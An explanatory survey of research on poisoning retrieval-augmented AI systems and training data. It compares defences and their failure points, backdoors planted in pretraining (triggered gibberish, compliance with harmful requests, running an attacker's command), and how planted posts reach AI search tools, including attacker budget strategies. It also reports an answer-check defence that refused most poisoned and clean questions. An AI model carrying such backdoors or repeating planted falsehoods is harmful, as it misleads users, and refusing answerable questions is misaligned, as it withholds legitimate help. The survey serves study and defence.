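### Answering from each text separately

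In 2024, Xiang and colleagues proposed a defence called RobustRAG. The model answers the question several times, reading only one retrieved text each time, and the system combines the answers, for instance by majority vote. A poisoned text can corrupt the answer based on it but can't affect how the model reads the other texts.

Suppose Tarrow's chatbot retrieves five texts about the footbridge, and the poisoned ones date it to 1950. A text without a date adds no vote. The table shows the votes for 1931 and 1950, in that order, assuming every poisoned text leads the model to answer 1950 and replaces the lowest-ranked genuine text.

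| Poisoned texts among five | All genuine texts give the date | Only the top two do | Only the top one does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5–0 | 2–0 | 1–0 |
| 1 | 4–1 | 2–1 | 1–1 |
| 2 | 3–2 | 2–2 | 1–2 |
| 3 | 2–3 | 2–3 | 1–3 |

When every genuine text gives the date, the first two poisoned texts have no effect on the vote, and the third decides it. Without a defence, the first poisoned text usually helped the attack most.

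The correct answer must win if the texts that give it outnumber the poisoned texts plus any genuine texts that make the same mistake. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler condition, that fewer than k/2 texts are poisoned, or at most two of five. That is enough only if all the genuine texts answer correctly. Zhang and colleagues found fewer than three supporting texts among the top five for most Natural Questions items, so one or two poisoned texts may often be enough to tie or win.

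Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) object in *RAGPart & RAGMask* that the method relies too heavily on the retriever, which must find many texts that each answer the question on their own. The method also has to run the model once for every text.

Jung and colleagues' tests show how voting changes what an attacker gains by planting more texts. They planted either ten plain PoisonedRAG texts per question or one CorruptRAG text, which dismisses the correct answer as out of date. The model, Llama-3.1-8B, read five texts per question. The first row below is the baseline, because its filter was so loose that it let through every genuine text and probably most of the poison.

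| Defence (HotpotQA) | Ten plain texts | One persuasive text |
|---|---|---|
| Loose filter for odd wording | 65% | 86% |
| Majority vote | 55% | 20% |
| RobustRAG, combining keywords | 53% | 51% |

With the loose filter, one persuasive text was more effective than ten plain ones. Ten plain texts worked better under the majority vote, because each text counts as only one vote, however persuasive it is.

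RobustRAG's keyword method held up less well against the single poisoned text, even though one text in five is well below half. HotpotQA questions require facts from several documents, so a genuine text read alone often can't answer them. The keyword method may have ignored texts that gave no answer, leaving few to outweigh the poisoned one, while the majority vote may have counted them. If so, the majority vote blocked the false answer on many questions without finding the correct one.

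### A median of separate forecasts

Lu and Zhang adapted the idea to their news forecaster. The system made one forecast from each article it kept and one with no article, then took the median. The table shows the share of eligible forecasts that rose from below 50% to above it because of invented articles.

| Invented articles | No defence | Separate forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 18% |
| 5 | 74% | 52% |
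| Gain from four more (points) | 18 | 34 |

With one article, the flip rate fell close to the noise floor of 12 to 13% under this defence. The average probability rose by 0.03, compared with 0.13 without the defence. But the defence nearly doubled the gain from four more articles, so an attacker facing it has more reason to publish them.

With five false articles added, the system usually combined about seven forecasts, about four of them from false articles. The median of seven is the fourth highest, so four high forecasts are just enough to control it. Questions on which the system kept only three false articles would have been safer, which may be why the flip rate was no higher than 52%. Some of those flips could also have come from adding articles, whatever they said, since neutral articles flipped many forecasts in the undefended system and this test had no neutral comparison.

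The defence also made the clean forecasts slightly better. Their Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.222.

### Voting over fragments of a document

RAGPart, the first of the two defences that Pathmanathan and colleagues propose, applies the vote to the search instead of the answer. It targets documents that rank highly because an attacker has added something to part of the text. The system cuts each document into F fragments and converts each into a vector. It then averages the vectors for every combination of g fragments, searches once per combination, and keeps the documents that appear in the most searches.

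Suppose an attacker plants A documents, each with b poisoned fragments. If averaging neutralises a single poisoned fragment, a combination is dangerous only when it contains at least two. The poisoned documents stay out of the final results if the dangerous share of each document's combinations is small enough:

[C(F, g) − C(F − b, g) − b × C(F − b, g − 1)] / C(F, g) < 1/(A + 1)

Here C(F, g) is the number of ways to choose g fragments from F. The two subtracted terms count the combinations with no poisoned fragment and with exactly one.

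The right-hand side shrinks as the attacker plants more documents. In the worst case, each poisoned document pushes the same genuine document out of the results in a different set of searches. If each of the A poisoned documents appears in less than 1/(A + 1) of the searches, the genuine document still appears in more than 1/(A + 1) of them and outranks every poisoned document.

Suppose two of five fragments are poisoned and the fragments are combined in threes. Three of the ten possible combinations are then dangerous, or 30%. This share must be below 50% for the guarantee to cover one poisoned document, below 33% for two and below 25% for three, so here the guarantee covers two documents but not three. Cutting the text more finely doesn't necessarily help. If four of ten fragments are poisoned, 40 of the 120 combinations of three are dangerous. That is exactly a third, the limit for two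 documents, so the guarantee covers only one.

The bound also assumes that each search returns at most one poisoned document. Pathmanathan and colleagues assume this to simplify the analysis, but a search would often return several documents planted for the same question. Their experiments used three malicious documents per question, so they don't test how protection changes with the number of poisoned documents.

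RAGPart also can't stop a document that is relevant throughout but false, such as one that calls Berlin the capital of France. Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that no defence at the retrieval stage can, because a retriever measures relevance, not truth. Many of the poisoned texts in earlier sections are of this type.

### When more poison is easier to detect

Some filters judge each retrieved text separately. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025) designed one such filter in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, partly because defences that combine several answers can fail when enough poisoned texts dominate the context. A small language model answers the question from each text, and the filter removes the text if words from the question and that answer appear in it too densely.

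When a filter checks each text separately, planting more texts doesn't make any one of them more suspicious. If the filter missed 10% of poisoned texts at random, at least one of five would get through 41% of the time. But texts from the same attack probably share the features the filter detects, so the real gain could be much smaller. Jung and colleagues tested a simple filter that removes texts containing a near-copy of the user's question. With that filter in place, the CorruptRAG attack succeeded 5.5% of the time with one text and 7.3% with ten, a difference that could be due to chance.

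The number of poisoned texts matters more when a filter compares the retrieved texts with one another. TrustRAG, a defence from 2025, groups retrieved texts by the similarity of their vectors and removes unusually tight groups. It also removes texts that conflict with the model's internal knowledge. Against this defence, CorruptRAG succeeded 30.0% of the time with one poisoned text per question but 8.3% with ten. Planting more texts hurt the attacker because all ten followed the same short template and formed a detectable cluster. Ten less similar texts might have done better.

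CamoDocs is an attack designed to make its texts less alike. Jung and colleagues tested it against TrustRAG on 1,000 HotpotQA questions, with 10 to 25 planted texts per question. The two middle columns show how much of the five-text context was poisoned before and after filtering.

| Planted texts | Poison before filtering | Poison after filtering | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 70% | 29.1% |
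| 15 | 93% | 71% | 26.8% |
| 20 | 93% | 66% | 24.0% |
| 25 | 95% | 48% | 19.0% |

Retrieval had already saturated at ten texts, so planting more could hardly increase the poison in the context. Jung and colleagues suggest that too many texts form a denser cluster, which TrustRAG then removes. The cluster may be denser because of how texts are selected. The model still received at most five, and the best-matching five of 25 are likely to resemble the question, and therefore one another, more closely than the best five of ten.

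The researchers made more texts by cutting the same drafts into smaller pieces, so the texts got shorter as their number grew, and shorter texts may be less persuasive. Between 10 and 20 texts, the success rate fell by five points while the poison left after filtering fell by only three. Clustering explains the drop at 25 texts better, because TrustRAG removed much more of the poison there.

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a detector that looks for repeated answers instead of similar vectors. It measures how strongly each word in a retrieved text influences the start of the model's answer, then checks whether the same influential words recur across texts. The table shows results with five retrieved texts, averaged over three small models and three benchmarks.

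| Poisoned texts among five | Questions flagged | Attacker's answer identified |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | |
| 1 | 10% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 23% | 9% |
| 5 | 88% | 81% |

TRACE flagged questions with one poisoned text no more often than clean ones. The share of questions flagged rises steeply between three and five poisoned texts because, at this threshold, a suspicious phrase must appear in at least four texts. Three poisoned texts can therefore trigger the alarm for the attacker's answer only if a genuine text also contains the phrase. When Chen and colleagues lowered the threshold to three, TRACE flagged 90% of questions with three poisoned texts.

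TRACE can't distinguish agreement among genuine sources from a coordinated lie. The false alarm rate rose to 39% on 17 questions for which at least three clean passages supported the correct answer, and most of these alarms flagged the correct answer as suspicious. With the thresholds unchanged, the rate on clean questions also rose from 13% with five retrieved texts to 58% with ten and 85% with 20.

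Chen and colleagues recommend TRACE only as a first screening, because real attacks are rare. If attackers targeted one question in 1,000 with five poisoned texts, an operator would see about 150 false alarms for each correct alarm.

### Whether a medium budget works best

If a vote defeats small attacks and a detector catches large ones, a medium number of poisoned texts could work best. TRACE was tested on the same kind of poison that Zou and colleagues used in their test of context share, so the two sets of results can be combined for a rough estimate. The second column below averages Zou and colleagues' black-box success rates over three benchmarks. The last column assumes that the system blocks every flagged question and that detection is unrelated to whether the attack would have succeeded.

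| Poisoned texts among five | Success without detection | Flagged by TRACE | Success if the system blocks flagged questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 10% | 44% |
| 3 | 82% | 23% | 63% |
| 5 | 100% | 88% | 12% |

At this setting, three texts would be the attacker's best choice, but that depends heavily on the threshold. With the threshold at three, the estimated success rate for three texts falls from 63% to 8%. At the loosest setting tested for a single text, TRACE flagged 68% of questions. That would leave a success rate of 15% for one text and at most 8% for three, so one text would be best. But the loosest setting identified the attacker's answer only 8% of the time, so most of its flags were probably coincidences that would also occur on clean questions.

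No experiment described here found such a peak directly. CamoDocs did best with ten texts, the smallest number it tested, and might have done better or worse with fewer. CorruptRAG did better with one text than with ten, but nobody tested the numbers in between. To show that a medium number of texts works best, researchers would need to run the same attack with one, three, five and ten texts against the same defence, without changing how the texts are written.

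An attacker would also struggle to aim for the peak, because it depends on how many poisoned texts reach the model. The attacker controls only how many to plant and may not know the retrieval depth or the defence.

### Checking where a text came from

The number of poisoned documents matters much less if the system can recognise them by their origin. Lu and Zhang allowed only articles from the 2,000 publishers that appeared most often in their news collection. When the attacker used five invented articles from obscure publishers, this cut the flip rate from 74% to 14%, about the noise floor. Clean forecasts were no less accurate.

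The list of approved publishers stopped protecting forecasts when the same articles carried those publishers' names. The articles then flipped 77% of forecasts, about as many as without the list. The list relied on a label that the attacker could write, and the forecasting model ignored publisher names, so it couldn't detect a false one. Lu and Zhang recommend evidence of origin that is hard to forge, such as signed news feeds or verified web domains.

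Models sometimes use credibility labels. In a test by Liang and colleagues, adding these labels to the texts cut the success rate of a graph attack from 89% to 46%. Reliable labels make a model that uses them safer, but forged ones may make it easier to fool, as Gemini's preference for prestigious institutions suggests.

A study of building regulations by He tested a filter that checked each passage's source file and hash against a register of official documents. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if the contents do. The test used the graph attack on 72 questions, with five planted passages per question. With the filter, the attack success rate fell from 0.157 to 0.023, and the system answered 86% of the poisoned questions correctly, up from 42%.

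When He ran the same attack with all his defences on, about 55 planted passages per question were still among the candidates. The filter removed them because they weren't in the register, so none reached the model as text. Planting more unregistered passages shouldn't change that. The few attacks that still succeeded probably worked through the graph, because LightRAG's descriptions of entities and relations don't record which document they came from. More poison could still have an effect that way, but He tested the defences at only one budget.

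A register can also exclude genuine documents. The researcher added a real 2026 amendment without registering it and asked 20 questions that depended on it. The system answered 17 correctly, compared with 16 when the amendment was registered. This doesn't show that the filter is harmless, because the amendment's wording had reached the model through the same unfiltered graph descriptions that carried the poison. Filtering those descriptions too would make the defence safer, but it would probably also hide genuine updates until someone registered them.

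### What a low attack success rate can hide

He's other main defence checked the finished answer. A smaller model compared each sentence with the evidence it cited, and the system withheld the answer unless the evidence supported every sentence. The table shows the effect. "Answered correctly" counts a refusal as a wrong answer, and the last column covers 78 questions that the attack did not target.

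| Defence | Attack success rate | Poisoned questions refused | Poisoned questions answered correctly | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42% | 90% |
| Register filter | 2.3% | 0% | 86% | 92% |
| Answer check | 4.6% | 72% | 5% | 15% |
| Register filter and answer check | 0% | 77% | 19% | 32% |

The answer check lowered the attack success rate by more than two thirds, mainly by making the system refuse to answer. The system answered only 28% of the poisoned questions, and the attack succeeded on 17% of those (4.6 ÷ 27.8), slightly more than without any defence. Judged only by attack success rate, the combined defence looks better than the register filter alone, but it gave far fewer correct answers.

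In the main set of runs, the check never found that the evidence contradicted an answer. It withheld answers, including most of the correct ones, because it couldn't confirm them. It also has a basic weakness against poisoning: a false answer can agree perfectly with the poisoned passage it cites.

Refusals also help an attacker who only wants to stop people getting the correct answer. In He's tests, switching on all three defences (the register filter, the answer check and a check on the graph) cut the attack success rate from 15.7% to zero but raised disruption, which is this attacker's goal, from 53% to 88%.

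A defence can reduce accuracy without refusing to answer, by removing texts the model needs. Jung and colleagues tested TrustRAG on NeoQA, a set of questions about fictional news events that no model could know from training. With no attack, TrustRAG removed 91% of the retrieved texts and accuracy fell from 29% to 6%, close to the 3% the model scored without documents. On HotpotQA, accuracy fell only from 49% to 44%. TrustRAG removed far fewer texts there, and the model could answer 37% of the questions from memory. Tests on questions that a model can answer from memory can therefore hide much of the accuracy that a defence loses.

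## Poison in training data: a fixed number or a fixed proportion

An attacker can also plant false statements in a model's training data. The model may then give the false answer without retrieving anything, so a defence that inspects retrieved texts would not detect the attack.

### How poison gets into a model's weights

A model's weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers that determine its output. During training, the model processes text in small batches and predicts each next token. After each batch, the training software adjusts the weights slightly to make that text more probable. Developers first train the model on a vast body of web text (pretraining), then on smaller, selected datasets that teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests (post-training).

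A model learns from every document in its training set, so a poisoned document doesn't have to rank among the top k retrieved, and the effect of adding more poison doesn't level off once poison fills those k places. But each document changes the weights only a little, and later batches can undo the change.

Poison is also harder to remove from a model than from a knowledge base. If Tarrow's chatbot retrieves a text that dates the footbridge to 1950, the operator can delete that text. If the model learned the date in training, deleting the text doesn't change the weights, so the developer has to retrain the model.

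Warning labels also help less in training data than in retrieved texts. Credibility labels on retrieved texts nearly halved the success of one graph attack. But *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that training on false documents changed a model's beliefs even when each document began by stating that it was synthetic and meant to instil a falsehood. The model could recognise the warning when asked about it, yet such warnings weakened the effect only for egregious claims.

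### How far the two hypotheses diverge

One hypothesis is that an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data, because clean text dilutes the poison. The other is that a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents is enough, however much clean text surrounds them. Earlier experiments usually assumed the first and let the attacker control a set share of the data, such as 0.1%.

The difference between the two hypotheses grows with the training set. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) used poisoned documents that averaged 1,680 tokens. Suppose 250 of them are enough in a training set of 12 billion tokens. The table shows what each hypothesis implies for larger sets.

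| Training tokens | Documents needed if the share is fixed | Documents needed if the number is fixed | Share that 250 documents make up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 250 | 250 | 0.0035% |
| 40 billion | 830 | 250 | 0.001% |
| 260 billion | 5,400 | 250 | 0.00016% |
| 10 trillion | 208,000 | 250 | 0.000004% |

At the commonly assumed share of 0.1%, an attacker would need about 155,000 such documents in the set of 260 billion tokens.

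### The experiment with 250 documents

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

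The poison taught the models a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger phrase. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish, so it was a response to a phrase rather than a false belief. The researchers compared the perplexity of the model's text (roughly, how improbable the text is) with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success.

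With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed, so the threshold lies somewhere between those numbers. The 250 documents worked about equally well on the 13-billion-parameter model and the 600-million-parameter model, although their share of the training data was 22 times smaller for the larger model.

In that comparison, model size and the amount of clean data rose together. Larger models learn more from each example, which could have offset the dilution of the poison. The researchers also used fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a small dataset) to teach one 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, which is evidence that the faster learning of larger models is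 not the whole explanation.

Clean text may dilute a backdoor so little because it almost never contains the trigger. Most of it is irrelevant to the attacker's target, like the jam recipes in Tarrow's knowledge base. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours.

### What clean data does to a backdoor

Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers. Another copy of the model had written the lists in response to requests that included the name Michael, under an instruction to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, and the fine-tuned model never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 lists written for other users without that instruction to the training data, the model answered in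 German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael.

In the poisoned lists, the name and the number task always occur together, so either could be the cue for German. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists leave only the name as the cue, because they include the task without the hidden trait. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect peaked at 59% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and disappeared when all or none were.

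The attacker still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. In a similar experiment with bird names, cutting the poisoned examples from 600 to 100 while keeping the training set the same size reduced the effect from 77% to 8%. The German effect disappeared when the poisoned lists had no trigger, so these results don't suggest that clean text would strengthen an ordinary false fact.

Post-training may raise the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs. Souly and colleagues left open whether their backdoors would survive it. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, including documents meant to make it run an attacker's command after a trigger. They then put the model through full post-training and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in 32 attempts.

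| Poisoned share of pretraining tokens | Approximate number of documents | Success after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 500,000 | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% |

Each rate comes from one training run, so the small rise in the last row is probably noise. Here 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, had almost no effect. But these documents were much shorter, and together they contained about 500,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the other study's 250. The experiment shows that 250 documents are not enough for every behaviour, but it doesn't show that the proportion of poison matters, because the size of the training set never changed.

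### Two thousand false medical articles

Alber and colleagues (2025) tested misinformation without a trigger in a *Nature Medicine* study. They replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with false claims about vaccines. In a passage quoted by Futurism, they report that 2,000 articles, which cost US$5 to generate, increased harmful content by 4.8%. NYU Langone, where the team works, says standard medical benchmarks failed to detect the poisoned models.

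The result is often cited as a percentage, but a test on a single training set can't show whether the poison's share of the data (0.001%) or the number of poisoned articles (2,000) mattered. In a set of 10 trillion tokens, the same share would require 200,000 articles, which would cost about $500 to generate at the same price per article.

The study also measured harm across the passages the models wrote, not belief in one chosen claim. A 4.8% increase could come from many small changes, so we can't infer from it how many articles would make a model reliably repeat a particular falsehood.

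### How many statements change one fact

*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) measured this more directly by further training existing models on false capitals, such as Berlin for France. With 1,000 false statements per country, eight models with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters preferred the false capital in 96 to 100% of direct tests. With 500 per country, two of the smallest models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases each.

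These counts suggest a threshold in the hundreds for short statements in a small, targeted training run. They don't show how many documents an attacker would need among the billions in a pretraining set. They also don't show whether larger models need fewer statements, because 1,000 brought every model close to 100%.

Researchers who want a model to act on a false belief often use far more text. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, generated 10,000 documents for each fact they implanted by ordinary fine-tuning. That was the number they used, not a measured minimum.

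A model that gives the false answer may still not use it in other tasks. Tian and Rizoiu tested this with a game in which the model answered yes-or-no questions about groups of cities. A fixed rule then used the answers to pick the capital from eight cards. After training on 1,000 false statements, the rule picked the false capital only 2 to 14 percentage points more often than after matched training on true statements.

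### Competition from true documents

The share of poison does matter when an attacker wants to damage a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that the increase in perplexity on clean text roughly follows

increase = C × (poisoning rate)^a

where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Here every clean document helps the model learn what the attacker is trying to spoil.

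A false fact falls between this case and a backdoor. Most clean documents don't mention the subject, but some contradict the false claim, and a larger training set may contain more of them. Suppose a set contains 100 documents that correctly date Tarrow's footbridge to 1931, and an attacker adds 250 that date it to 1950. The false documents make up 71% of those that give a date. If the set and the number of correct documents both grow 20-fold, the same 250 make up only 11%. If the added text never mentions the bridge, they still make up 71%.

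Experiments that mix true and false statements suggest that the proportion of false ones matters. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) further trained models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on statements about 52 facts. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9% of the time. At 50%, they gave it 27 to 33% of the time, and at 90% or more, over 55%. Because the total amount of training stayed the same, a higher proportion also meant more false statements and fewer true ones, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the proportion from the effects of those numbers.

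Even with equal numbers of true and false statements, the models usually favored the true answer, partly because they had already learned many of the facts in pretraining. Correct answers may also have an advantage of their own. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), each problem appeared once with the correct answer and once with a corrupted one, and the models still favored the correct answer when the errors followed a pattern they could learn.

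In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) held the poisoned share of the training data constant while increasing the size of the model and its training set. The poison favoured one company over a rival, in pairs such as Boeing and Airbus. The largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, was trained on 20 times as much poison as the smallest, with 65 million. If only the number of poisoned examples mattered, the effect should have grown, but before post-training it stayed about the same. This supports the fixed-share hypothesis only weakly, because each training set repeated the same 40 question-and-answer pairs and the extra poison may have added little.

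Post-training then removed more of the effect in larger models, leaving about 40% in the smallest model but less than 15% in one with 709 million parameters. Hu and colleagues found the opposite for a backdoor with a more ordinary trigger. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the backdoor's success rate after post-training was 13% in a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 93% in one with 4 billion. So it is unclear whether the effect of poison will generally persist more in larger models.

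No one has shown that the fixed-number result applies to facts. A direct test would plant the same number of false documents in larger and larger training sets, first keeping the number of true documents on the subject constant and then letting it grow. None of these studies did both. The evidence on competition suggests that a fixed number might be enough for an obscure fact that the added text never mentions, while a well-known fact would require more false documents as the number of true ones grew.

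### Correcting a fact after training

Training on more clean text doesn't necessarily remove a false fact. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, the false capitals appeared alongside the true ones in training, and models began 121 of 165 answers with the false city. After 2,048 further weight updates on text that didn't mention those countries, the count rose to 146.

Training on the correct capitals worked much better, at least when the researchers asked directly. When false statements had replaced the true ones in the original training, corrected models preferred the true capital in at least 96% of comparisons. But in the card game, they led to the right card only 11% of the time, about the same as guessing. After the same correction, models that had never been poisoned scored 88% in the game, and models originally trained on both true and false statements scored 83%.

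## What the curves imply for the risk to shared sources

In most of these experiments, the researchers put the poison in place themselves, and nobody deleted it. Someone who wants to change what AI systems report from Wikipedia, Reddit or the news has more to do. The argument that such attacks are both cheap and dangerous rests on five premises:

1. An outsider can publish on the sources that AI systems use.
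2. The false text stays up long enough for a system to read or copy it.
3. Ordinary questions lead the system to that text.
4. A few such texts are enough to change the answer.
5. Nobody notices before someone acts on the answer.

An attack fails if any one of these steps fails. If each step worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, the attack would work 33% of the time. But even a low success rate could matter, because many people ask about the same subjects and one false text can reach all of them.

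### Publishing where AI systems look

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) put 120 questions to ten AI search tools, including ChatGPT, Google AI and China's Doubao and DeepSeek. The 20 sites that each tool cited most supplied between 20.5% (DeepSeek) and 70.8% (Baidu's Wenxin) of its citations. On average, ordinary users could post on about eight of a tool's ten most-cited sites. The researchers then tried to open accounts and post harmless text on 22 sites. Fifteen had low or medium barriers to both opening an account and posting, and 18 published posts within minutes or with no visible delay.

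Counting the sites that let anyone post overstates an outsider's access, because those sites may also carry pages that only their staff can write. Some heavily cited sites are also hard to post on. Reddit makes new accounts earn a reputation first and deletes many posts, while Toutiao, Doubao's top source, requires 1,000 followers. Tools also differ in how often they cite sites with user posts. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* reports that pages from sites such as Reddit and YouTube made up 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research but 0.4% in OpenAI's equivalent.

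### How long a false text lasts

People who build training sets and research knowledge bases usually work from periodic copies of Wikipedia, not the live site. If someone changed the date of Tarrow's footbridge just before a copy was made and an editor corrected it an hour later, the copy would keep the false date. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini and colleagues (2023) examined 18 months of English Wikipedia's edit history and found that about 32% of corrections came more than an hour after the bad edit. They estimated that an attacker could get false edits into 6.5% of articles in a given copy, the figure Zou and colleagues cite. Across 35 other languages, the median estimate was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%.

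Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, and they concede that bans and limits on rapid editing would probably keep an attacker well below 6.5%. That objection applies to mass vandalism. Bans matter less to someone who makes one edit to a single article, and the estimate means that roughly one such attempt in 15 would succeed. The researchers also suggested holding each copy back for a day so that it can include later corrections. Editors reverse about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day.

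Some falsehoods last much longer. *Deep-Research Agents* describes how one editor's hundreds of invented articles on Russian history went unnoticed on Chinese Wikipedia for over a decade. Deleting a page doesn't necessarily end its influence. Liu and colleagues deleted all 27 articles from one of their experiments after 11 days. Citations fell, but Doubao was still citing the deleted articles when the experiment ended four days later.

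These results don't show how long a harmful claim would survive on a site with active moderators. Liu and colleagues wrote their posts to comply with each site's rules, and *Deep-Research Agents* tested its attacks without publishing anything. After an early version of that paper appeared, moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements recognised that people were already trying such attacks there and changed how they moderate.

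### Whether ordinary questions lead to the text

In the 2026 conference paper *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues tested whether a retriever would find planted text at all, using 11 public collections and 100 questions for each. Unless they added words chosen to match the question, the planted text never reached the top five results, because genuine documents on the subject always outranked it. Retrieval depended on how many competing documents closely matched the question, not on the size of the collection.

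This is strong evidence against assuming that planted text will be retrieved, but it applies less to false facts. The planted text in that test was a command to the model, unrelated to the question, whereas a false statement about a footbridge resembles questions about the footbridge. In the forecasting study by Lu and Zhang, the retriever found the invented articles 84% of the time, with no tuning of the wording. The forecaster's filter then gave them an average relevance score of 5.8 out of 6, compared with 3.4 for genuine articles. However, Lu and Zhang wrote each article for a question they already knew.

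An attacker on the open web can get around that problem by adding a comment to a page that many related searches already return. *Deep-Research Agents* tested this by altering search results on the researchers' own computers. Across 11 groups of related questions, one altered page reached three open research agents in 57% to 76% of runs. The altered page almost never reached them for questions about supplements for muscle gain or weight loss, because few user-written pages kept appearing in those searches. In a later test with 460 more varied questions about supplements, the altered text reached the agent 21.5% of the time.

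For new pages, the choice of site can matter more than the number of texts. Liu and colleagues wrote five pairs of matching articles and put one of each pair on a site that AI tools often cite, the other on a site they rarely or never cite. The article on the often-cited site always showed up first. On the other sites, it took at least 20 articles before any tool used one. On a self-hosted WordPress blog, 40 articles had no effect within a week.

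### Whether a few texts are enough

The laboratory curves are the best support for this premise, since the first text often produces most of the gain. Liu and colleagues looked for the same pattern on live search tools. They invented six similar subjects and posted between one and 20 articles about each on Sohu, a Chinese site. They then asked all ten tools five questions about each subject and counted the citations.

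| Articles posted | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 24 | 61 | 65 | 80 | 98 | 128 |
| Citations per article | 24 | 31 | 13 | 8 | 7 | 6 |

Articles after the second added less, but each column covers a different subject, so some of the variation may be unrelated to the number of articles. ChatGPT and Alibaba's Qwen cited none of the articles.

A citation also doesn't mean the tool adopted the claim. In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues posted articles on three subjects and planted distinctive invented details in each. Over the following week, the tools cited the articles in 17.5% of answers and repeated the details in 7.5%. The most successful invention was a concept that eight of the ten tools cited. Southern reports that four tools picked up an invented concept, which probably refers to the same experiment but counts only the English-language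 tools.

Once a tool had cited an article, it repeated the planted details in 32% of later answers about the invented concept, compared with 4.7% for an invented product and 3.5% for a topic that people were already debating online. Competition from other pages is a likely reason for the lower rates. The invented product was also new to the web, but questions about what to buy bring up real products as well. In a follow-up with ten more invented subjects and three posts on each, the tools repeated the details in 28.8% of answers. A few texts seem to be enough to get planted details repeated when nobody else has written about the subject, but they are much less reliable when others have.

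In *Deep-Research Agents*, altering one page led the agents to mention an invented product or service in 22–37% of reports, depending on the agent. Altering three pages raised the range to 33–46%. Most of the increase for the agent OmniThink came from finding an altered page more often, while the increase for Co-STORM came mainly from mentioning the product more often once it had found one.

### Whether anyone notices in time

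Readers could check an answer by opening its sources, but many don't. Futurism's *It's Comically Easy to Trick ChatGPT Into Saying Things About People* mentions a study in which people were 58% less likely to click a link when an AI summary appeared above it. Opening the links may not help, either. In 2025, the Columbia Journalism Review tested eight AI search tools and found that they confidently gave wrong answers and sometimes made up links.

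The answer itself may offer few clues that it was poisoned. In the *Deep-Research Agents* experiments, poisoned and clean reports on the same question were more alike than clean reports on different questions about the same topic, because the poison changed only a sentence or two.

People catch some false answers, and the publicity can lead companies to fix them. A fix doesn't help anyone who asked earlier, and a published correction may not reach the model. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about false claims circulating online. Some models repeated the claims even after Full Fact had published articles about them.

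None of these studies measured whether people acted on a false answer, so this premise has the least direct support. It probably holds more often for some uses than for others. Someone who gets a false customer-service number may call it within seconds, while several people usually check a building plan before work starts.

### One text each for many questions, or many texts for one

Suppose an attacker can publish 100 articles and wants to flip as many forecasts as possible. The table applies Lu and Zhang's flip rates to four ways of dividing the articles.

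| Articles per question | Questions covered | Forecasts flipped | Articles per flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 56 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 33 | 23 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 20 | 15 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 11.2 |

Ten poisoned articles on one question change its answer more reliably than one article does, but an attacker would change more answers by spreading the ten across ten questions. In general, if S(N) is the success rate with N texts on a question, spreading the texts out is better for the attacker whenever S(1) is greater than S(N)/N. This is always true when each text after the first adds less to the success rate than the one before it. It is also true for Gemini Deep Research. Its success rate doubled from 27% with one document to 54% with three, but that is 18% per document.

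The calculation assumes that all questions are worth the same to the attacker, every article costs the same, and articles on one question don't affect another. It also assumes that the attacker chooses only questions on which the clean forecast is below 50%, because the flip rates cover only those. If half the chosen questions were already above 50%, every figure in the third column would halve, but their order would stay the same.

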